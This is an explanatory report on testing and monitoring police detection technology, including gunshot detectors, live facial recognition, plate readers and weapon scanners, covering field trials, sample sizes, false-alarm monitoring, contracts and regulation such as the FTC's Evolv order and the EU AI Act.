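Arrest counts aren't necessarily more reliable. According to The Conversation (2026), Detroit's police chief told a budget briefing in March that ShotSpotter had led to 256 arrests in 2025, but told a city council meeting in May that it had led to 78. The figures may use different definitions, but without those definitions neither can show how often alerts are correct.

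On December 2, 2026, Phoenix approved up to $6.1 million for five more years of a competing system, FireFLY. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) describes an internal police evaluation in which response times in the targeted areas fell from 18 minutes to 12. A police commander acknowledged that too many factors affect crime to credit the sensors with the drop in crime there. A limited 2021 study found "preliminary support" for FireFLY and recommended a more rigorous evaluation. Buchanan asked the police for more recent evaluations but had not received any by publication. He doesn't report FireFLY's precision or recall, and ShotSpotter's figures can't be used instead because the two systems have different sensors and software.

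## How to test a system before it is used

Police records leave recall and precision uncertain mainly because nobody knows how many shots were fired. A test before purchase can avoid this problem by using seeded events, which testers stage in the real setting so they can count how many the system catches. To measure false alarms, they run the system on live sound or video while nobody acts on its alerts, which is called silent running. A detector could pass the seeded test by flagging everything, or silent running by flagging nothing, so a buyer needs both.

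A full test has nine steps:

1. Write down what people will do when an alert arrives.
2. Fix pass marks for recall and false alarms.
3. Freeze the software version, its settings and the sensor positions.
4. Choose sites and seasons that are absent from the vendor's data.
5. Stage known targets and count how many the system catches.
6. Run the system silently and count its false alarms.
7. Search a sample of recordings without alerts for missed targets.
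8. Test the reviewers and dispatchers as well as the software.
9. Report the results for each condition, including the worst.

### Pass marks that follow from the response

The planned response determines how many false alarms a city can tolerate. The rule p > C / (B + C), explained earlier, gives the lowest precision, p, at which answering an alert is worthwhile. If t targets occur per day and the detector has recall r, it produces rt correct alerts a day. Precision then stays at or above p only if

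false alarms per day ≤ rt(1 − p) / p

Suppose a city has two outdoor shootings a day, requires 80% recall and wants at least half of its alerts to be real. The system must then detect 1.6 shootings a day on average, so the city can accept up to 1.6 false alarms a day across the whole network. If only one alert in five has to be real, it can accept 6.4. In a school district, guns are so rare that the same calculation would allow almost no false alarms. The district can instead set one limit based on how many alerts its reviewers have time to check, and a much stricter one for alerts that reach the police.

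Testers should set pass marks for both recall and false alarms before they see any results. British police have one only for false alarms in live face recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Official guidance suggests fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 people. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) cites this limit but gives no minimum for recall.

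The limit is also looser than it sounds. On its website, Essex Police lists 16 deployments in which cameras saw about 281,000 faces and the software raised 145 alerts, none of them recorded as wrong. The software could have raised about 281 false alerts as well and still met the limit, but then only 34% of its alerts would have been correct.

### One version, in unfamiliar places

If the vendor updates the software during a test, the results combine data from two versions. Testers should therefore record the software version, threshold and camera positions, and restart the test if any of them changes. They should also test the product the city is buying. Essex Police had said it would use a facial recognition threshold of at least 0.6 to treat demographic groups fairly, but that figure came from tests of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight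 live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Different vendors' scores have no common scale, so a threshold that is safe for one product may be unsafe or useless for another.

The testers, not the vendor, should choose the sites, preferably at random from a map. They should leave out any camera or street the vendor used to adjust the software, because testing there would cause the data leakage described earlier. The test should also cover the times of year that cause trouble locally, such as early July for a gunshot detector and dark, wet winter afternoons for cameras. A city that can't wait a year can limit its first approval to the conditions it has tested.

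### How many targets to stage

A detector with recall r catches all of n independent targets with probability rⁿ. At a recall of 90%, it would catch 29 out of 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). If a detector catches all 29 in a test, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its recall is above 90%. Twenty-eight targets are not enough, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%, which is above the 5% limit.

As a quick estimate for any rare error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n trials without an error. When n is large, a system with that error rate has about a 5% chance, (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, of making no errors in n trials.

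If the detector misses some targets, the testers need more of them to support the same claim:

| Recall to be shown | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 targets | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

A good detector can easily fail a small test. If the test requires it to catch all 29 targets, a detector with a true recall of 98% would fail 44% of the time. With 61 targets and two misses allowed, it would pass 88% of the time, while a detector with 90% recall would pass only about 5% of the time. The testers have to choose the number of targets in advance. If they stage 29, see one miss and then continue to 46, they give a weak detector a second chance to pass.

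These numbers apply to each condition for which the city wants a guarantee. Testing near and far targets by day and by night takes four sets of 29, or 116 targets in all. Testers should be cautious about the worst result, because one of many small groups can look bad by chance. A detector with 95% recall in each of ten conditions, tested on 29 targets per condition, has a 43% chance of missing four or more in at least one. Testers can check whether the weakness is real by repeating the test in that condition with new targets.

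### Redwood City, 1997

An early test of ShotSpotter followed many of these steps. *A Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* (Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues, 1999) describes a test of eight rooftop sensors covering about a square mile of Redwood City, California. The researchers randomly selected 32 places, 22 from blocks and intersections with at least one gunfire call in the previous year and 10 from those with none. They also assigned the weapons and the number of rounds at random.

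Over two days in June 1997, a police officer fired blanks at these places while a researcher and a company technician watched the system in the dispatch center. Neither the officer nor the technician knew the next location in advance, except for the first event, which the researchers excluded because the company had learned its time and place.

| Weapon | Events | Detected | Recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
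| Shotgun | 10 | 9 | 90% | 56% to 99.7% |
| Pistol | 13 | 10 | 77% | 46% to 95% |
| Assault rifle | 8 | 5 | 63% | 24% to 91% |
| All | 31 | 24 | 77% | 59% to 90% |

The ranges, calculated from the counts, overlap too much to show which weapon was hardest to detect. The researchers wanted 120 events, but the police suggested 20 to avoid an uproar in the neighborhood. With 120 events and the same recall, the range for all weapons would have been about 69% to 85%.

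The report also gives a location rate of 84%, which is higher than the detection rate. The software located only 14 of the 31 events by itself, and a technician located another 12 after adjusting the software's settings. A police department without a technician would have received locations for fewer than half of the events.

Several choices in the trial helped the system. The researchers avoided rush hour, when traffic is loudest. When a sensor failed, they postponed shots until it worked again, though real shootings also happen while sensors are down. They also replaced the rifle at five places because the system had trouble detecting it. They say this greatly helped the result, but based on their detection rates, keeping the rifle would have lowered overall recall only from about 77% to 74%. The sensitivity settings changed during the trial, so it did not test a single configuration. However,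 the trial used blanks, which produce a weaker sound than live rounds, and this probably lowered recall.

The system failed to locate 2 of 21 events at places with earlier gunfire calls and 4 of 10 at places without any. A difference this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in 15, so this is weak evidence. A plausible explanation is that both residents and sensors may miss shots where buildings block the sound. If so, a test held only at places with earlier gunfire calls would overstate recall elsewhere.

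Mazerolle and colleagues could not measure the false alarm rate because a local ordinance banned the firecrackers they had planned to set off. Their trial therefore doesn't show whether the system could tell a gunshot from a firecracker, the sound most likely to be mistaken for one. The trial is also nearly 30 years old, so its design is more useful to a buyer today than its results.

### Volunteers in real crowds

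Live face recognition differs from gun detection, but its British trials show how to run a seeded test among uninvolved people. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, collected data at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Mansfield (2023) reports in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* that 405 recruits, mostly extras from acting agencies, walked past the cameras among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. The recruits were not on the live watchlist, so they couldn't disturb the police operation. The researchers later replayed the video through NEC's NeoFace software with a test watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs.

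The testers used each walk twice, once with the recruits' photographs on the list, when the software should raise an alert, and once without them, when any alert was false. This gave them about 4,000 trials of each kind with known answers. They ignored alerts for members of the public because they couldn't check who those people were.

The same design would also work for a license plate reader. Testers could drive their own cars past the cameras and compare the readings with the real hot list, first with their plates added and then without. They could also include plates that differ by one character from a listed plate, since those are the most likely to cause a false match.

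The software recognized the recruits on 89% of walks. With the full list, it raised a false alert on 0.30% of walks. Mansfield expected about 0.017%, or one in 6,000, with a typical London watchlist of 10,000, assuming false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list. That may not hold if a few bad entries cause most of the errors. Essex Police blamed poor watchlist images for all four false alerts in its first 76 deployments. So a test should use the department's own list as well as a large artificial one.

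The average also hides weaker results. On the most crowded day, the software recognized recruits taller than 170 centimeters on 91% of walks but shorter recruits on only 77%, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. Weapon detectors could have the same problem in a full school corridor, and a test in an empty building would not reveal it.

Heat disabled the cameras in Cardiff, and after they were replaced, the software recognized far fewer people until the researchers changed the settings to accept smaller and more turned faces. Without recruits, the police might not have noticed the drop. Adjusting the settings for the London footage raised overall recall from 85% to 89%. The researchers chose these settings on the same video they used for the final score, so recall on new footage may be slightly lower.

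All five days were sunny, and the recruits were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, the test was much harder than searching with ordinary still photographs of the recruits, for which the same software ranked the right person first every time.

### 89% on recorded video, 51% on the street

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) repeated the test on the same 2022 video with the software used by Essex Police. At a threshold of 55, recall was again 89%, ranging from 84% to 93% between deployments. NEC's software did worst on July 16, but Corsight's did worst on July 7, when NEC's recall was 90%. A buyer therefore can't assume that the worst conditions for one product are also the worst for another.

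Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested Corsight's software in Essex itself. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford during the trial. Biometric Update reported that the system recognized only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the same threshold of 55.

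This gap is much too large to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. The replay used good summer video from other forces' cameras, while the Cambridge trial also tested the Essex cameras, their positions and the local light. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to deciding whether to use the vans in Essex. Essex Police says both studies show the algorithm "performs at a high level," but that is hard to accept for a recall of 51% unless someone had set 51% as an acceptable result before the test.

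The force's deployment records could not have revealed the problem. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists 350 positive alerts and four false ones from the first 76 deployments. The system would have missed about 43 wanted people if recall was 89% and about 340 if it was 51%, but the records would look the same in either case.

The false alarm rate is also unclear. Jennings counts 2,586,230 faces seen, but the force's website gives a little over 108,000 faces scanned for the same number of deployments. With four false alerts, the rate is about one in 650,000 by the first count and one in 27,000 by the second. One count may include the same person many times. A test plan should define what counts as one event before counting begins.

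### Why repeated trials are not independent

The sample sizes above assume that each trial is independent. Ten walks by one person are not independent, because software that recognizes a person once is likely to recognize them again. The National Physical Laboratory therefore calculated recall separately for each of 401 recruits and used the variation between recruits to estimate the uncertainty.

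The standard error of the Corsight result was 0.9 percentage points. If all 3,988 walks had been independent, it would have been about 0.5. The walks thus provided only as much information as about 1,200 independent ones. In general, for n trials in groups of m,

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always have the same result. With ten walks per person, the laboratory's figures imply a ρ of about 0.26. At that value, testers who fired ten shots at each place would need about 98 shots to learn as much as from 29 independent ones. False alarms can cluster too, and all seven of Corsight's false alerts at this threshold came from three people.

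For gunshots at one street corner, ρ may be much higher. If a wall blocks the nearest sensors, the system is likely to miss all 29 shots fired there. If ρ is 1, those 29 shots count as a single trial. The Redwood City researchers counted each place as one event, however many rounds they fired there. Testers with a limited number of rounds should therefore fire once or twice at many places instead of many times at a few.

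The recruits also shared the same five days. If each deployment counts as one observation of Corsight's recall, the 95% range for the average widens from about 88%–91% to 84%–94%. The range for one new deployment would be even wider. The number of sites therefore matters more than the total number of trials for predicting how a system will perform somewhere new.

### Silent running and the search for misses

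During silent running, alerts go only to the test team, which compares them with the recordings. A trial in which police act on the alerts is less safe because a false alert can lead officers to stop an uninvolved person. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* describes ten "operational" trials by London police between 2016 and 2019 that targeted people wanted by the police instead of volunteers.

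The team needs a rule for real emergencies. Anyone who sees an actual gun while checking a silent alert must be able to call the police, and the team then counts the event separately.

The recording usually shows whether a license plate or video alert was right, but it often doesn't show whether a sound was a gunshot, so the team should search for casings after each gunshot alert. Testers can also stage harmless events to see whether they trigger false alerts. They can set off fireworks near the microphones, where the law allows, and carry phones, umbrellas and shiny snack bags past the cameras.

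The 3/n rule also applies to time. Thirty camera-days without a false alarm are still compatible with a rate as high as 0.1 per camera per day, which would mean 700 false alarms a day across 7,000 cameras. To support a rate below one per camera per month, the team needs about 90 camera-days without a false alarm, and to support a rate below one per camera per year, about 1,100. The upper limit rises if false alarms occur during the test. For example, ten in 1,000 camera-days would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 17 per 1,000.

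These camera-days should come from many cameras over many days, because one shiny door handle can set off the same camera every afternoon. Five hundred cameras would provide 7,000 camera-days in two weeks, but would record only those two weeks of weather.

The team should also check some recordings that triggered no alert. This works well for plate readers, since every passing car has a plate. If testers write down the plates of 300 cars from ordinary video and the software reads 93% of them correctly, the result is accurate to within about three percentage points.

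The search is much less informative when targets are rare. Suppose a gunshot detector rejects 100,000 sounds, 1,000 of which scored just below the threshold. The team listens to 200 of those 1,000 and finds four shots, which suggests about 20 in the whole group. It then listens to 300 of the remaining 99,000 and finds none. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the 99,000, or 990 sounds, could still be shots. The search is good for finding near misses and checking whether the threshold is too high, but only staged targets can give a useful estimate of recall.

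### Testing the reviewers and dispatchers

The National Physical Laboratory's tests left out the operators who check alerts. Testing reviewers separately, with images chosen for the purpose, would only partly fill this gap. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026), a study sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that people's success in spotting false matches varies with the algorithm and its security settings. A likely reason is that different software makes different mistakes, some easier to see than others. If the same holds for weapon detection, a vendor's figures for its reviewers apply only to the detector and threshold those reviewers used.

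The best test images are the false alarms from silent running, mixed with pictures of staged guns from the same cameras. The reviewers should not know which alerts are staged. Guns should also be rare, because reviewers who see one in every third image will look for guns more eagerly than they would after months of false alarms from objects such as umbrellas. The testers record the share of guns that the reviewers forward, the share of false alarms that they cancel and the time they take. The sample sizes are the same as for the software, so a reviewer team has to forward 29 of 29 independent staged guns to support a rate above 90%.

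The last part of the test is a drill that covers every step from the camera to the dispatch desk. In the drill, a reviewer should cancel an alert after it has reached several phones, since the process failed at this point at Kenwood High School. The testers check who still acts on the cancelled alert and whether the dispatcher can see the cancellation. For plate readers, they can remove a test car from the hot list and measure how long other agencies keep receiving alerts for it.

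These drills must never send armed officers to a person holding a replica. Dispatchers can use a training copy of their system and stop before sending a car. They should know it is a drill, but not which alerts the reviewers will cancel.

### Public test programs and standards

Public test programs can help rule out weak software, but most test only one part of the system. The US standards institute NIST compares face recognition algorithms on images it supplies. According to Policing Insight, the top 16 all miss fewer than 1% of matches with false positives held at 0.3%. Recall can be lower once cameras and moving people are involved, as in the Essex trial, although that trial did not test the same algorithms.

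For video, the UK Home Office created i-LIDS, a library of surveillance footage for testing whether software detects events such as an intruder in a fenced area, an abandoned bag or an illegally parked vehicle. NIST's ActEV program measures how many human and vehicle activities software misses at a given rate of false alarms over time, a measure that suits continuous video. Neither was designed around drawn handguns, so a good score on either is weak evidence that a product can detect one.

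Standards mostly describe how to measure and report accuracy, without setting a score that a product must reach. The National Physical Laboratory followed ISO/IEC 19795, an international standard for testing biometric systems. Part 1 sets out general principles, and Part 2 covers two kinds of test. A technology evaluation runs software on stored data, as the laboratory did with the 2022 video. A scenario evaluation tests a complete system with volunteers in a setting that imitates real use. Guidance from NIST (2024) explains which accuracy measures to use for live face recognition and how to obtain them.

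A buyer should ask which standard a certificate refers to and what the tester measured. Essex Police's impact assessment lists an accreditation under ISO 42001, which concerns how an organization manages AI, not how often its software is right. The assessment also cites an audit by the British standards body BSI and lists four standards for it, one of which concerns medical image modeling for 3D printing. Jennings writes that no nationally agreed standard for live face recognition existed when the force chose its supplier, so each force had to look for independent tests itself.

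### Staged events, cost and delay

The main scientific objection to staged tests is that they differ from real events. Volunteers walk toward the camera as instructed, while a robber may keep a gun low and turn away. In the experiments described earlier, weapon detectors trained on staged footage did very badly on real crimes. Testers can make the staging harder by having actors draw a replica while moving, in poor light and among other people, but they can't remove the difference entirely. A failed test is therefore usually stronger evidence than a passed one. If a detector misses a third of the guns that cooperative actors hold up, it is unlikely to do better in a robbery. But some staged tests are harder than real use. For example, a detector that misses blanks that are quieter than real shots may still detect real gunfire. Testers should therefore state whether each difference probably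 makes the test easier or harder than real use.

Cost is a weaker objection. Redwood City and the county sheriff paid the company $25,000 to install and maintain the trial system and later bought it for $85,000. Choosing the sites at random cost almost nothing, and the firing took two days. Cities can also share expensive tests. The National Physical Laboratory has used the recordings and photographs from 2022 to test at least four products, including the Cognitec software in Britain's national police database (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) and its planned replacement from Idemia (National Physical Laboratory, 2025).

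Vendors may gradually adjust their products to shared test data, and shared data can't test a customer's own cameras. It would be sensible to run one large shared test for each product and a small seeded test at each new site. In Essex, even a small seeded test would have revealed the difference between 89% and 51%.

The most serious objection to testing first is delay, because a detector that works could save a life while the city is still testing it. Essex Police credits its first 76 deployments with 120 arrests, all before the independent results came out in March 2026. Some of those people might otherwise have stayed free for longer. But testing with actors need not have delayed deployment by two years, because the force spent the first seven months of 2024 on procurement and testing before deployment and could have hired the actors then.

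The timing of a test also affects what a buyer can do with the results. The Cognitec software was already in use when the laboratory tested it, so the Home Office had to respond to bias in a working system, partly by asking for an inspection (*Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*). The Home Office says the findings on the Idemia software will inform its settings, operator training and rollout.

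A city can shorten the delay by approving the least risky uses first. A school could let reviewers see alerts once the seeded test is complete, but keep the link to police dispatch off until silent running and the drill are finished. The reviewers could still call the police if they saw a real gun. If a gunshot detector passes in spring, the city could let officers respond to its alerts in spring conditions, then run it silently again around the Fourth of July.

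## Checks after purchase: monitoring, contracts and law

A passing test result applies only to the software version, the cameras or microphones, and the seasons covered by the test. All of these change after purchase, so the buyer has to keep measuring errors and needs a contract that gives the vendor a reason to correct them, though few laws require either.

### Why a passed test expires

Vendors can update the software on every customer's system at once, with no visible change to the equipment. Most updates probably help on average, but an update that does so can still make the system less accurate in a particular condition. The safest check is to run the old and new versions on the same live data, with only the old one sending alerts. Staff then need to examine only the events on which the two versions disagree. If the new version drops 12 of the old one's alerts and adds 40 others, staff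 have 52 recordings to check.

Moving a camera can matter as much as changing the software. For example, remounting a plate reader higher on its pole gives it a steeper view of every plate. A new building can also block sound from reaching a microphone. In both cases, a small seeded test at the affected site is enough, because the rest of the network is unchanged.

New plate designs cause a slower decline. Suppose a plate reader gets 95% of old plates right but only 50% of a new design, and another 1% of cars carry the new plates each month. After a year, overall accuracy is 0.88 × 95% + 0.12 × 50%, or 89.6%. That is a drop of more than five points, but less than half a point a month, so nobody comparing one month with the last would notice. Each result should therefore also be compared with the original test.

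Seasonal changes are easier to handle because they repeat each year. A July count of false gunshot alerts should be compared with the count from the previous July, not from May.

### Counting false alarms each week

A simple monitor needs only a count and a limit. If false alarms occur independently at an average of λ a week, the chance of exactly k in one week follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

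If four a week are normal, the chance of ten or more in a week is 0.8%, and the chance of nine or more is 2.1%. Ten is therefore the lowest limit that chance alone would reach in fewer than 1% of weeks. A count of ten justifies an inquiry, though it doesn't prove that the detector has become worse.

| True average per week | Chance of ten or more in a week | Average wait for a signal |
|---|---|---|
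| 4 (normal) | 0.8% | 123 weeks |
| 6 | 8% | 12 weeks |
| 8 | 28% | 3.5 weeks |
| 12 | 76% | 1.3 weeks |

The monitor detects a tripling of false alarms almost at once but is slow to detect a rise from four to six a week. A quarterly total works better for small changes. At an average of four a week, 52 false alarms are expected over 13 weeks, and 71 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the true average rose to six a week, the quarterly total would reach 71 about 80% of the time.

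A district that monitors 100 schools separately needs a higher limit. With a limit of 10, at least one school would exceed it by chance in more than half of all weeks. A limit of 14 reduces that to less than 1% of weeks, but it also delays the discovery of real problems.

False alarms are often not independent, since one car or object can cause many of them. The inquiry should therefore first group the alerts by camera, plate or object, and then check for recent updates and repairs.

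Unusually low counts also deserve attention. If false alarms average four a week, the chance of a week with none is 1.8%, and the chance of two such weeks in a row is about one in 3,000, so a dead microphone is a more likely explanation than luck.

Counting false alarms can't reveal a loss of recall. If the vendor raises the threshold without telling the customer, false alarms fall and the detector appears to improve, even though it misses more guns. Testers therefore have to keep staging targets. If they stage ten each quarter for a detector with 95% recall, three or more misses would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If recall had dropped to 70%, three or more misses would occur 62% of the time, so testers would detect most such losses within two quarters.

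### Records to keep

The monitor depends on records that many buyers don't have:

- the outcome of every alert, with "no evidence either way" as a separate answer from "harmless cause found"
- later corrections, for instance when police find casings the next day
- missed targets that came to light through a 911 call, a victim or a staged test
- the software version, threshold and position of every sensor, with the date of each change
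- hours when a sensor was out of service
- for plate readers, the list entry behind each alert and the date somebody last confirmed it
- the time and result of every human check, including cancellations

Software should not fill in an outcome by default, as it did in Los Angeles with "no action taken". Police also have to keep their definitions fixed. If officers start spending 10 minutes at a scene instead of 30, they will find less evidence, and the share of unconfirmed alerts will rise even though the detector has not changed.

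### Penalties for both kinds of error

A contract can influence where the vendor sets the threshold. Suppose it fines the vendor an amount m for each miss and an amount a for each false alarm, and a reviewer is looking at a sound with probability p of being a gunshot. Publishing it risks an expected fine of (1 − p)a, and dismissing it risks pm. A vendor that wants to keep its fines low will publish when

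p > a / (a + m)

This has the same form as the earlier rule for when an alert is worth answering, p > C / (B + C), where C is the cost of answering a false alert and B is the benefit of answering a true one. If the city sets the fines for false alarms and misses in the ratio of C to B, the vendor's interest matches the city's. If the fine for a miss is nine times the fine for a false alarm, the vendor does best to publish any alert with more than a 10% chance of being real. If there is no fine for false alarms, it does best to publish everything. Under New York's contract, false alarms even raise the vendor's score.

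The fines work only for errors that somebody can prove. If police can prove half of the misses but only a tenth of the false alarms, a nine-to-one ratio in the contract becomes an effective ratio of 45 to one, and the vendor's best limit drops from 10% to about 2%. The city could multiply the fine for false alarms by five to compensate. A better solution is for independent experts to judge a random sample of alerts each quarter and count misses with staged targets. Random sampling also prevents either side from choosing the examples.

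The buyer or an independent laboratory should keep the staged recordings, the list of which events were staged, and the outcomes. A vendor that has the test recordings can tune its software to them, even without meaning to. The vendor needs some examples of the software's mistakes to improve it, so the buyer can hand over part of the collection and keep the rest for the next test. The contract should also let the buyer publish the results and cancel after repeated failures, and require the vendor to give notice before each update.

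Keeping recordings puts privacy at risk, since street microphones can pick up speech and plate archives show where people have driven. A few hundred randomly chosen recordings per quarter, deleted after review, would be enough for monitoring.

Renewal is a good time to ask for such terms. On September 1, 2026, the city council in Springfield, Illinois, withdrew an ordinance for a three-year, $1.1 million ShotSpotter contract while the mayor sought changes to the agreement (Gardner Lara 2026, *ShotSpotter stalls*).

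### New York's refusal to register a renewal

New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, stopped a ShotSpotter renewal in February 2025 on procedural grounds, not because of the detector's accuracy (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). The original contract provided for a three-year renewal, to December 2027. The new documents added an option for a fourth year at an annual fee of $85,097 per square mile. City procurement rules did not allow the added option. The police department had also signed the renewal without the legal approvals that the changed terms required.

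Lander's office said its 2024 audit played no part in the decision, because its power to register contracts covers only procedure. Lander could not have used the audit to refuse a procedurally correct three-year renewal from the police, even one with the same faulty performance measure.

Lander nevertheless used the announcement to criticize the system, saying it sent officers to backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. That claim goes beyond the evidence because it counts every unconfirmed alert as a false alarm. The criticism of the contract is stronger because the contract had no penalty for false alerts. In the six months the auditors reviewed, officers answered 7,262 alerts that police never confirmed as shootings. At the audit's average of 32 minutes each, that took about 3,900 hours.

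### The Evolv order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a vendor for deceptive advertising, whatever the vendor's contracts say. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of claiming, without adequate support, that its Express scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. It also challenged Evolv's claims that the scanner was faster and more accurate than metal detectors, reduced false alarms and cut labor costs by 70%. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

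The complaint covered the missed knife and the 50% false alarm rate described earlier, as well as a more sensitive setting that Evolv introduced in 2023 to find more knives. Evolv said that even with this setting some knives would get through, false alarms would increase and schools might need more staff. Inside Global Tech, a technology law blog, quotes the FTC's allegation that the difference between Evolv's scanners and metal detectors was "solely a marketing distinction", since the scanners detect only metallic objects.

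A federal magistrate judge signed the agreed order on December 5, 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms. Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labor costs or test results only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. That means qualified people have gathered and evaluated the evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Evolv must also keep customer complaints and copies of its advertisements, which would help the FTC check later claims.

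Some schools that signed between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023, also gained a right to cancel within 60 days of a notice from the company. The order excludes schools that bought 15 or more scanners, added scanners more than 45 days after first using them, or ran a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. The reason for the last exclusion is presumably that a pilot showed those schools what they were getting. A pilot would have shown them the false alarms, but they had little chance of noticing what the scanner missed unless they staged weapons.

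The order doesn't set a minimum recall or a maximum false alarm rate, require a test in a school, or impose a fine. Evolv could comply by making no accuracy claims at all. Buyers would then get less false information, but they wouldn't learn any more about how accurate the product is.

Evolv denied wrongdoing and said the FTC had not challenged its "core efficacy", according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. The case concerned advertising, and no court ruled on how well the scanner works. But the FTC alleged that the scanner had missed weapons and flagged laptops and binders, so the settlement is not evidence that it works well.

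The commissioners approved the action unanimously but disagreed about the cancellation right. Melissa Holyoak objected that it rewrote existing contracts instead of preventing future violations. Ferguson considered it a proper injunction because it stopped Evolv from holding customers to contracts won through misrepresentation. A school that wants the option to leave a multi-year deal should therefore write it into the contract rather than rely on a regulator to secure it.

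### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires more of developers, but only if their systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires such systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Developers must also declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the systems before sale against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. It permits trials in real-world conditions, but doesn't require one at each customer's site.

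Even these duties may not apply to gunshot detectors, plate readers and weapon detectors. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list all three among police systems that would generally fall outside the Act's high-risk category for law enforcement. The reasoning is that plate readers focus on vehicles and gunshot detectors analyze sounds, not people. This describes the software's input correctly but ignores what can happen to people after an alert, as with the family in Aurora who ended up on hot pavement because of an alert about a vehicle.

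The Act also treats systems for dispatching emergency services as high-risk, and the Commission's draft would include software that detects an emergency without a call if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. One of the draft's examples is a wildfire system that triggers a dispatch or clearly recommends where to send staff, even though people still make the decisions. By that reasoning, a gunshot detector that automatically sends a patrol car would probably be high-risk, while one that only informs a dispatcher probably would not. The classification depends on the purpose the developer states, so two customers could have nearly identical software under different rules.

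The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

The duties also don't apply until December 2, 2027. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards developers are supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Until the others are published, developers have no agreed standard for what "appropriate" accuracy means.

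### Federal, state and city rules in the United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterward. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes, which comes close to requiring a field test, but the memorandum doesn't specify one at each site. It also doesn't bind city police and school districts, which buy most of the systems described here.

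At least 28 states have statutes that expressly address plate readers, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures cited in State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026). The measures debated in 2026 mostly concern privacy:

| Place | Measure in 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | executive order, signed in September | who may access plate data, for what purpose and for how long |
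| California | bill, failed by early September | retention, access and sharing |
| New York State | bill, passed by lawmakers in October | private plate readers, with police exempt |
| Los Angeles | Police Commission vote in July | public input and a commission vote before any new contract |

The Missouri order followed reports of officers misusing plate searches, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Kehoe Signs Executive Order Establishing Safeguards on Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). California's bill (CalMatters, *‘Don’t Flock me’*, 2026) was the legislature's fifth failed attempt to regulate Flock cameras, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). New York's bill puts consumer protection officials in charge of regulating private plate readers, according to Crow's Nest's *New York passes license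 plate reader bill* (2026).

Limits on access and retention can reduce the harm from abuse, but they don't make alerts more accurate. A police force that deletes every reading within a day could still stop the wrong driver an hour after a camera misreads a plate. None of the four measures is about testing accuracy in the field. A rule could set numerical minimums, as Britain's national standards do for the capture and read rates of plate cameras.

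Gun detection depends even more on contracts and general AI policies, and cities don't always carry out those policies. McDonough (2026) reports in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* that New York City had only partly implemented recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI. A policy that covers only "AI" may also fail to cover a gunshot detector, because police and vendors can dispute whether it counts as AI. A rule covering any automated alert that leads to a police response would avoid that dispute.

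The Los Angeles Police Commission could require a test of plate readers on the city's own streets before it approves a new contract. Four days after the police announced that they would end their Flock contract, the commission learned that the department was negotiating a new one, according to Los Angeles City Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026). The commissioners voted that any new plate-reader contract, with Flock or another company, must come before them, but they did not require a test.
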